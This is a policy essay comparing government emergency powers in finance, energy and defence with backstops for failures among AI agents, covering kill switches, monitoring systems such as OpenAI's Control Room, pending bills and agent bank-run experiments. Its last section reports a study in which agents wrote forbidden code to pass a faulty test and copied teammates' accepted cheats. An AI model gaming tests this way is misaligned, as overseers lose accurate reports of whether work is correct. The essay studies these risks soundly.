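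| Exchange Stabilization Fund (1934) | Treasury operations to steady the dollar's exchange rate | The Treasury secretary, with the president's approval |
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act (1935) | Temporary orders to run power plants or connect lines | The energy secretary |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Government orders that companies must fill first, and loans or purchases to expand production | The president, who delegates to departments |
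| Systemic risk exception (1991) | Protection for a failed bank's uninsured depositors and other creditors, even if a cheaper option exists | Two-thirds of the Fed's board and of the FDIC's board, then the Treasury secretary after consulting the president |

Officials stretched their financial rescue powers in 2008, and Congress then narrowed them. In 2020 Congress lifted some of the new limits for a few months, then added others.

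### Stretching the rules in 2008

Thousands of banks had failed by 1932, and Fed officials worried that sound businesses could no longer borrow. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, they urged Congress to act, and the result was section 13(3), which let the Fed lend to such businesses directly. The Fed made just 123 business loans under it, worth $1.5 million in total, and lent nothing to non-banks from 1936 to 2008. In November 2008 the amount outstanding reached $710 billion. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020).

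Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend but not to buy assets. To take doubtful assets off the books of Bear Stearns and AIG, the Fed set up new companies and lent them money to buy the assets. These companies owned little else, so the Fed bore most of the risk, much as if it had bought the assets itself.

The Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund just as inventively. Money market funds invest in short-term debt, and many people treat them like bank accounts, although they have no deposit insurance. On 16 September 2008 a large fund that had lent to Lehman announced that its $1 shares were worth 97 cents, and investors rushed to leave similar funds. Three days later the Treasury pledged up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds, which held more than $3 trillion, although the guarantee had little to do with exchange rates. The run soon eased.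 The Treasury paid no claims and collected about $1.2 billion in fees.

Regulators also invoked the systemic risk exception five times in 2008 and 2009. Congress had meant it for closing failed banks, but none of the five cases involved a failed bank. In one case, the FDIC guaranteed new debt issued by banks across the country, including healthy ones.

Even read broadly, no existing law let the Treasury buy shares in hundreds of banks. The Treasury got that power only on 3 October 2008, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Liang and colleagues think such powers came so late that a better outcome was probably impossible, even with everything the government did afterwards.

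### What Congress took away

The law that let the Treasury invest in banks also banned it from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. The Treasury's power to make new investments expired in October 2010, and Congress hasn't created a permanent replacement.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law of 2010, restricted the other powers:

- The Fed may use section 13(3) only for programmes open to many borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. It may not set up a programme to save a particular company or to take assets off that company's books.
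- The Fed must give Congress the borrowers' names within a week and publish them a year after a programme closes.
- The FDIC may use the systemic risk exception only for a bank that has already failed. A guarantee of bank debt across the whole industry now needs approval from Congress.

A 2015 Fed rule went further by requiring that at least five companies be eligible for any emergency lending programme. It also bars the Fed from lending to a healthy firm to help it rescue a failing one, as the Fed did when JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns. The Fed's $85 billion credit line to AIG would now be illegal too. The Fed can still make ordinary secured loans to individual banks.

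In return, Congress gave regulators a power called orderly liquidation authority, which lets them take over a failing financial company and wind it down gradually, much as the FDIC does with banks. Supporters of Dodd-Frank argued that this made loans to single firms unnecessary.

### Which limits held in 2020 and 2023?

| Limit | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No special loans to save a single firm | Held | Held |
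| The Fed may lend but not buy company debt | The Fed lent to companies it had set up, which bought the debt | Not tested |
| No Treasury guarantee of money market funds | Congress lifted the ban until the end of the year | Not tested |
| No industry-wide guarantee of bank debt without Congress | Congress approved one in advance, but the FDIC didn't use it | Held |
| Systemic risk exception only for failed banks | Not tested | Held, but regulators protected every depositor at two banks |

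In March 2020 the Fed again used specially created companies, this time to buy corporate bonds. Dodd-Frank didn't prevent this, because its ban covered only taking assets from a single company. The Treasury didn't need its temporary power to guarantee money market funds, because the Fed lent banks money to buy the assets the funds were selling. The Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to protect the Fed from losses on most of its new programmes, and on 27 March Congress provided at least $454 billion more for the same purpose.

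Congress narrowed the powers again that December. It barred the Fed from reopening its programmes for corporate bonds, state and city debt, and medium-sized businesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* reports. Some senators had wanted to ban similar programmes too, but the final law banned only programmes of the same design.

The Fed could still create a different lending program in March 2023, when it lent to banks against bonds at face value. The FDIC's promise to depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank was also legal, because both banks had already failed. The FDIC expects that promise to cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from 110 other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures: The FDIC's Systemic Risk Exception* (2026). According to the same report, Dodd-Frank's limits on the Fed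 did not prevent a forceful response in either crisis.

But neither crisis tested the most important limit, because no company like AIG was about to fail. Regulators have not tried orderly liquidation on a firm of that size, so nobody knows whether it would prevent a panic.

### Europe's limits

The European Central Bank calmed bond markets in 2012 with a programme that many Germans thought illegal. They argued that the ECB was financing governments, which the European treaties forbid. Germany's constitutional court said in January 2014 that the programme probably exceeded the ECB's powers, and asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling. The European court upheld the programme in June 2015. A year later the German court accepted this on conditions, including that the ECB limit the amount of its purchases from the outset.

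The legal doubt lasted almost four years, but the panic in Italy and Spain did not return. Investors evidently thought the ECB would win or find another way to help. It is unclear whether the promise would have worked as well if the ECB had needed to buy bonds on a large scale while the case was pending.

The European Union has also tried to make creditors pay for bank failures. Under rules fully in force since 2016, shareholders and creditors must normally absorb losses equal to at least 8% of a failing bank's liabilities and equity before it can receive outside rescue money.

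Europe's rules for failing banks have made creditors bear losses in some cases, but a determined government can still protect them. When Spain's Banco Popular failed in June 2017, its shareholders and junior creditors lost everything, and Santander bought the bank for €1 without any public money. Later that month, Italy closed two banks in the Veneto region under its national insolvency law instead of the European procedure. It spent about €4.8 billion, offered guarantees of up to €12 billion more, and protected senior creditors.

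### Emergency orders to power plants

While Congress was restricting the financial powers, the energy secretary kept broad authority over the electricity grid. Section 202(c) lets the secretary issue temporary orders in wartime or in an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of power or fuel. In 2015 Congress made these orders easier to follow by excusing plants, for 90 days at a time, from environmental rules that conflict with them.

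The Department of Energy can issue these orders quickly. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., asked for one on 11 October 2026 and received it the next day, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The department also issued an emergency order during the Texas freeze of 2021, but such an order cannot get a frozen plant running.

The department used the power for 16 events between 2000 and 2024, and for 23 more by the start of October 2026, according to the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Grid operators had requested many of the recent orders as routine responses to storms and heatwaves. But since May 2025 the department has also ordered seven power plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, apparently without a request from any grid operator.

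The first was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged replacement supplies, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Michigan and others sued, and on 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the department's first order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The court held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of serious harm that calls for immediate action by the federal department, and that long-term planning belongs to the states.

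The first order had expired more than a year earlier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, had pointed out before the ruling that the 90-day limit makes it hard to get a court decision before an order expires. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and, on 13 November, issued a seventh order for the plant, effective until 12 February 2027. Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open and wants to recover its costs from electricity customers (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

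The department has a real concern, because it projects that demand will grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030 and that supply could fall short for hundreds of hours a year if many plants close. A group of states led by West Virginia told the appeals court that the ruling weakens the department "at a hard moment for the grid", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports. But the court's reading seems sensible, because states have several years to respond to a shortage forecast for 2030. Under that reading, the department can still act in a blackout or a freeze.

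### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It originally also allowed the government to seize property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Most of what remains expires unless Congress renews it.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act to address many shortages, including those of ventilators in 2020 and infant formula in 2022. In 2026 President Trump invoked it to speed up weapons production during the war with Iran (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October money under the Act also went to a pipeline that will carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

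Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a way to subsidize industries they favour. The pipeline is a good example, since it won't relieve any immediate shortage. But the Act's broad wording also makes it useful in emergencies that Congress didn't foresee in 1950, such as the shortage of infant formula.

### Do the limits do more harm than good?

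Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the American response in 2008, warned in *The New York Times* ten years later that officials would have weaker tools in the next crisis. They said Congress had taken away or restricted powers that were critical in stopping the panic, including the FDIC's guarantee of bank debt and the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds. However, Bernanke had earlier said it was appropriate to end loans to single firms, because regulators could now use orderly liquidation instead.

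Others think the limits are still too loose. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said Dodd-Frank had failed to rein in the Fed. The House twice passed bills to restrict section 13(3) further, but they never became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said such restrictions would "essentially repeal" its remaining ability to act in a crisis.

Supporters of limits mainly cite moral hazard and accountability. Calomiris and colleagues argue that banks manage their risks more carefully if they know in advance which risks the government won't cover. Emergency powers also let a few officials commit enormous sums without a vote in Congress. Officials with broad powers may also act too early. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other banks might have survived in March 2023 without the promise to depositors, though nobody can be sure.

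Limits on rescue powers do less to reduce moral hazard if investors expect Congress to lift them in a crisis, as it did in 2020. Limits on one kind of rescue may also push governments towards another. Calomiris and colleagues compared 40 countries and found that those whose central banks had strong rescue powers in 1960 tended to have less generous deposit insurance in 1980. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that taking away the Fed's powers might not reduce total protection.

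The argument about accountability seems stronger. The Fed acted within days in 2020 and 2023 even though it needed the Treasury secretary's approval and had to publish borrowers' names, although the prospect of being named could make some companies reluctant to borrow. Banning a power outright is riskier, because officials may discover during a panic that they need it.

### Will the authority exist next time?

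Whether existing legal powers are enough depends on what kind of help the next crisis requires. If sound banks run short of cash, the Fed and the FDIC already have the powers they need. Existing powers also cover a short emergency on the power grid.

If large banks lose most of their capital, as in 2008, the Treasury will probably need a new law before it can buy their shares. The Fed also can't make a special loan to save a large insurer or investment firm. Congress has usually acted in the end. It passed the 2008 rescue four days after the House voted it down, and in 2020 it approved emergency money two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Calomiris and colleagues found that central banks' rescue powers in 12 countries changed little from 1960 to 2010 except in response to crises. But Silicon Valley Bank failed within two days of the start of its run, so a rescue that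 has to wait for Congress could easily come too late.

Past losses are therefore a somewhat optimistic guide to future ones, even for a country that has always managed a rescue. In the invented country used earlier, a crisis costs 10% of a year's output with a rescue and 40% without one. If there is a 90% chance that officials will have the authority they need in time, the expected loss is 13%. At 70%, it is 19%, almost double the 10% the country lost in past crises.

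## Do comparable backstops exist for failures among AI agents?

As of December 2026, companies and governments have several ways to stop AI agents in an emergency, but almost nobody has promised to supply what people would lack once the agents stopped. The main exception is finance, where a central bank can lend to a troubled bank whether people or agents caused the trouble.

### How agents can fail together

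In the failures considered here, each agent does roughly what its owner asked, and the harm comes from many agents acting at once:

- A run: agents that manage companies' cash read the same alarming report and all move their deposits out of one bank.
- An outage: the model behind thousands of agents stops working, and so do the orders and payments that those agents handled.
- A spreading error: one agent enters a wrong figure in a shared database, and other agents base their decisions on it.

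Such failures are more dangerous when agents share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies let agents manage their cash, and each agent has a 1% chance of acting on a false report about a bank. If the agents make mistakes independently, about ten withdraw money, too few to trouble the bank. If they all run on the same model and read the same report, there may be a 99% chance that none withdraws and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten withdrawals in both cases, but the shared model creates a risk of a bank run.

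Many users already depend on a few providers. On 11 December 2024, a change OpenAI made to its monitoring software disrupted all its services for more than four hours. Agents did not cause the outage, but it would have affected any agent that relied on those services.

It can be hard to tell who should stop a failure among AI agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or shop uses it as an agent. The agent may then recruit other agents for parts of its task. No single company controls the whole chain or fully understands its risks.

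### Halts and loans that already operate

American stock exchanges stop all trading, usually for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close until the next day. They stopped trading four times in March 2020. The rule applies to every trader, including AI agents, but it doesn't cover crypto markets, where agents can hold and move money without a bank.

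Central bank lending also works no matter who is withdrawing money, but a retailer whose AI agents had paid the wrong suppliers would not normally qualify for it.

Outside finance, the quickest halt usually comes from the company that hosts the model, which can suspend a customer's account or take the whole model offline. OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its own research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how it works:

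1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses.

The job can take up to 35 seconds to stop after the order because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. The system covers OpenAI's research but not its customers' agents. The company says it has separate ways to take its public models offline.

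Any halt of this kind only prevents new output. It can't reverse a payment an agent has already sent, and it doesn't affect a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

### The American order of June 2026

A government has already caused a provider to switch off models in public use, using a law meant for something else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company cut off all users late the same day, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans.

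The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. It considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely the export control law of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

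Officials had used an old power for a problem it wasn't designed for, much as the Treasury did in 2008 when it guaranteed money market funds. The temporary block is good evidence that a government can get a major model switched off within a day if the provider cooperates. It is weaker evidence that a government could contain a failure among agents, which might involve several providers at once. Export licensing also doesn't help customers who need a replacement.

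### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework (Fortune, 2026) and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This is probably the nearest thing to a general power over models already in use, but it is a tool for enforcing regulations and would be slow in an emergency. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its highest level of risk, but the promise is voluntary and doesn't cover agents already in use.

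California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A similar law in New York, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets officials order a shutdown. Reports filed days after an incident can help prevent the next failure but cannot stop one that spreads in minutes.

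### Bills before Congress

No federal law guarantees that American developers can shut their AI systems down, according to a supporter of new legislation quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lieu's narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers.

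| Bill | Main power | Could it stop agents already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The commerce secretary could block releases and issue emergency halting orders | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Less clear |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Less clear |
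| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to stop a model's output, suspend accounts or shut the model down | Yes, after certain incidents |

The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders matter because a power to block releases wouldn't necessarily stop a model that thousands of agents already use. The bill's sponsors want to reserve these orders for a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The orders would be available almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months.

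Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. No answer from the department within five days would count as a refusal, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Roll Call (2026) reports that ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill fits a single runaway system better than a failure among many. The department could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Suppose agents built on four companies' models together cause $200 million of damage, $50 million per company, while every agent pursues the goal its owner gave it. Officials might argue that each model helped cause the whole loss, but a company could reasonably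 reply that its model hadn't reached the threshold. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system, so it wouldn't apply to many smaller firms running downloaded models.

One useful provision would make the department consider, when setting its rules, requiring companies to be able to move users' work from a halted model to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure.

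None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January must start again. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

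### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

Researchers have designed halts specifically for failures that emerge from many agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose a controlled market in which agents buy services from one another. Automatic monitors would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power. The response would depend on how serious the problem was:

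1. The market raises transaction costs or limits the number of requests for the fastest agents, or for one part of the market.
2. If that isn't enough, it pauses all non-essential activity.
3. Overseers work out what went wrong and contain it if necessary.
4. The market reopens.

Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has already passed to others, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose tracking every delegated task. Each agent would need a registered identity tied to a legal owner and would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways.

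These conditions are hard to meet because many of today's agents use ordinary websites and payment systems, and nobody can observe or pause them all. Moving them into a controlled market would make them safer but less useful, and the more outside connections the market allowed, the more ways a failure could spread beyond it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and say their design is for future networks of agents.

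Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the response should depend on the cause of the failure. Breaking the connections that sustain an accidental failure should end it, so automatic, easily reset circuit breakers are appropriate. An AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt, so officials should impose increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

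| Severity | Accidental failure | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious disruption of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Class 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, separating parts of national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power |
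| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher warns that automatic breakers are usually unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could deprive people of food, water and medical care. For the milder classes, the framework's weakness is that someone has to identify the kind of failure early. Gruetzemacher doesn't address detection and verification, and accepts that complex interactions among agents can look like a deliberate attack. Officials who mistake an attack for an accident may reset the breaker and let the attack continue, while those who make the opposite mistake may shut down networks that hospitals need.

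Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. That is plausible inside a single company, as Control Room suggests. A national circuit breaker would be harder to introduce, since it would need clear legal authority and access to systems that many companies run.

### Starting again after a halt

A halt can cause a second failure when it ends. OpenAI reported that a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing power to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several models' servers out of service, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. In another outage, customers' software kept retrying failed logins, and OpenAI found that the extra traffic slowed recovery in one region.

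Grid operators face a similar problem, so they reconnect customers in small blocks. Gruetzemacher suggests that AI systems similarly restart in a limited "safe mode" until checks are complete. Providers already restore their own services after a fault, but there seems to be no public plan for the order in which agents from different companies should restart, or for who would decide it.

### Who would pay for the losses?

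Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to deposit money before taking on a high-risk task. If the agent acted negligently or maliciously, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. They also recommend insurance with risk-based premiums. The SAFE AI Act could increase demand for such insurance, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

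Private insurers may struggle with failures that happen together. Suppose each mistaken withdrawal in the earlier example costs a company €1 million. An insurer covering 1,000 independent agents would pay about €10 million after a false report, which it could plan for. If the agents shared a model, the insurer would usually pay nothing but would occasionally owe €1 billion, which might bankrupt it when its customers needed the money.

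The state could act as the insurer of last resort for AI failures. American nuclear law offers a partial precedent. Reactor owners must buy private insurance and then share larger losses among themselves, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle losses beyond that. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that governments require AI developers to buy state insurance for disasters too large for private insurers. Riskier developers would pay higher fees, based partly on surveys of experts.

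The fee is hard to set. If the state would owe €6 billion after a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair total fee is €60 million a year. If the true chance is 5%, the fair fee is €300 million. With so little experience of such failures, experts could easily disagree by that much. A fee set too low would subsidize the riskiest developers. The proposal still has an advantage over an improvised bailout, because developers would pay something in advance and have a reason to reduce their risk.

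### What agents' users would still lack

Backstops in other crises supply six things. Only two of them, cash and legal permission, have a public equivalent already operating for failures among AI agents, and both equivalents have large gaps.

| Supply | Nearest counterpart for AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Central bank loans to banks that agents have destabilized | Operates, but only in finance |
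| Capital | Deposits from agents' owners and insurance to absorb losses | Proposed |
| A promise | State cover for losses too large for private insurers | Proposed |
| A restart | Providers' own recovery plans; a coordinated restart in safe mode | The first operates; the second is proposed |
| Physical goods | Spare computing power, or staff who can take over the work | No dedicated public reserve seems to exist |
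| Legal permission | Export controls and the EU's power over models; new emergency orders | The first two operate; the orders are pending |

The legal powers for dealing with failures among AI agents are mostly powers to prohibit, and the bills before Congress concentrate on stopping models. In a banking panic, governments also grant permission, for example by letting banks close for a few days. Companies hit by a failure among agents might need similar relief, such as a right to delay payments that their agents promised by mistake.

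Deposit insurance doesn't fill the gap either, because it doesn't refund a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account.

The lack of any reserve to replace the agents' work may matter most, because it also makes the agents harder to halt. If a port relied on agents to schedule its ships and had kept only enough trained staff to handle a tenth of the traffic, halting the agents would close most of the port. Officials would have good reason to hesitate, even if they had the power to do it.

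## Would such backstops work for AI agents?

If AI agents started a run on a sound bank, a central bank could probably stop it by lending the bank cash. Existing backstops would do much less about a faulty model, or about bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, because more money wouldn't fix either problem.

Past backstops worked best under six conditions:

- Participants mainly feared what the others would do. Promises did little for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose losses were real.
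- Someone outside the failure had what was missing. France had power to send to Spain, but Argentina's central bank had too few dollars.
- Help could arrive in time, as the Atlanta Fed's cash did in Tampa.
- Participants believed that the promise covered them. Large depositors in Indonesia knew that it didn't.
- Somebody had the legal authority to act.
- Whatever had stopped could start again.

The table applies them to three possible failures.

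| Condition | Agents withdraw deposits | A widely used model develops a fault | Bad behaviour spreads between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly a coordination problem | Yes, if the bank is sound | No | Partly, since agents copy one another |
| An outsider has what is missing | Yes, cash | Only if a working substitute exists | Only someone who can reach the agents and their shared records |
| Help can arrive in time | Perhaps, if lending is automatic | A halt can, but a repair may take weeks | Mainly at the start |
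| Participants believe it | Likely, but untested | Matters little | Early warnings help |
| Authority exists | Yes | In part | In part |
| A restart is possible | Yes | Yes, but without a common plan | Yes, with fresh agents |

### Agents withdrawing deposits

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) let AI agents play the depositors of a simulated bank. In these experiments, called FRAIL, fifteen agents each deposit 1 unit of money. The bank keeps 1.125 units in cash and has 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if the bank holds them to the end but 0.85 if it sells them early. Depositors who wait are due 1.114 units each. If they all wait, the bank ends up with 18.2 units, enough to cover the 16.7 it owes. If they all withdraw early, each gets back only about 0.93.

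An episode lasts up to twelve rounds. In each round, the agents see the bank's overall position from the round before, but not what any other agent did. Each reports how likely it is to withdraw, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether it does. All the agents in an episode use the same model. Fu and colleagues tested seven models and ran five episodes with each model under each set of rules.

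The bank failed in 77% of the episodes without agreements, even though nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. It failed every time with four of the seven models and never with one from DeepSeek. Fu and colleagues then let the agents promise to stay, and the software enforced those promises.

| Rules | Bank failures in 35 episodes | Average deposits committed |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 27 (77%) | None |
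| The bank pays depositors who promise to stay | 16 (46%) | 8.9 |
| The bank asks for unpaid promises | 10 (29%) | 10.2 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 9 (26%) | 11.9 |

Early promises mattered because they limited how many depositors could still withdraw. If a depositor who leaves gets back just 1 unit, the bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine, because to cover each one it has to sell assets early that it needs to pay those who stay. Once seven depositors have committed, the other eight can't bring the bank down and have no reason to run. Under the coalition rules, agents committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round. Across the experiments, 82% of episodes succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This is only a correlation, since the models that commit early may be the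 ones that would have stayed anyway.

Paying depositors for commitments worked less well because the payments used up the bank's safety margin. If the bank agrees to pay seven depositors an extra 0.05 each, it owes another 0.35 and can survive only six withdrawals, so seven commitments no longer protect it. The agents playing the bank therefore made few paid offers, and the number of commitments grew slowly.

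The 26% figure combines very different results across models. With coalitions, five of the models saved the bank in all 25 of their episodes, but the two OpenAI models lost it in nine of their ten. In a similar experiment, where eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, unpaid promises requested by the borrower worked slightly better than coalitions. Without agreements, 83% of episodes in that experiment failed.

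FRAIL probably overstates how readily such agents would run. An agent that reports a 10% chance of withdrawing in every round has a 72% chance of leaving within twelve rounds, so the bank could fail even if every agent strongly favoured staying in each round. But the result doesn't depend on one set of numbers, since 17 of 20 episodes without agreements still ended in failure when Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better returns.

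The coalitions resemble the clearing houses that once pooled banks' resources in a panic. Fu and colleagues did not test an outside lender, such as a central bank, but their figures suggest that one should have worked. A loan of 13.9 units would have let the bank pay every depositor, and the bank would later have collected about 17 units from its assets. The agents might well have believed a promise to lend that much, since one agent that saw 5.6 units of certified commitments and no withdrawals put its own chance of leaving at 5%.

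The main difficulty would be acting in time. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theory model to argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. In a later policy brief (2025), they recommend "triggered facilities", which provide help automatically when preset conditions are met. Automatic lending would leave no time to judge whether a bank is solvent, so the central bank would have to examine the bank's assets and agree on collateral beforehand.

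### A fault in a model that many firms use

A promise of support cannot repair a faulty model, so firms need someone to stop the harm and then supply a substitute. The rescuer may be using the same model. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most institutions, including public ones, to end up running the same few models. If a central bank's own systems use the faulty model, the failure would affect the bank too.

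Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, work out mathematically when a circuit breaker can help. If the harm is reversible, the breaker works when detecting the fault and reacting to it take less time than the fault needs to do serious damage. The average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / I)

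where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms and I measures how much each check reveals. In their example, monitors check a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, with α at 0.001 and I at 0.2. They detect the fault after about 3.5 seconds and need another 0.05 to react. The agent would take 20 seconds to exceed its limit on borrowing, so the breaker works. If the monitors checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

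Adding monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes, for instance because they all read the same model's output. If a single monitor's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the average of N monitors has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

Ten independent monitors would reduce the variance by 90%. If the correlation r between monitors is 0.5, ten would reduce it by only 45%, and no number could reduce it by more than half. Detection time depends mainly on this variance, so even a thousand monitors with that correlation could only roughly halve detection time.

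Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring, however good, does not reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. If such disasters arrive at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), or about 9.5% over five years at a rate of 2% a year. Only prevention lowers the rate, for example by denying agents the ability to take the dangerous action.

This conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions that the irreversible act is instantaneous and that monitoring can't change how often it happens. They acknowledge that a compulsory delay would change the result. If a bank holds every large payment for ten minutes, a breaker that reacts within seconds can cancel a wrong one. The result also concerns only the first disaster. If a faulty model would send 1,000 wrong payments in an hour, stopping it after the first ten prevents the other 990.

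Using different models reduces the risk of a shared fault, but simply adding more agents doesn't. Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents using different models may fail together if they follow one another more closely under stress. Their figures are illustrative and don't come from real deployments, so they are better evidence of which safeguards can work in principle than of how likely a failure is.

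Money can still help after some of these failures. For example, an insurer can repay a firm for a wrong payment, but it can't make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that agents have no general equivalent of bank capital, which can absorb any loss measured in money.

### Bad behaviour spreading between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. The agents were given programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Vaid counted forbidden code that passed the faulty test as cheating.

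When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid then tried several ways to contain the cheating.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
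| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no verdict, with the same warning | 20% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But they suggest that correcting the record after the first failure contains the spread only weakly, because agents that have seen the cheat may still copy it. Accepting a cheat seems to give other agents both permission and a working method, and rejecting it removes only the permission. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

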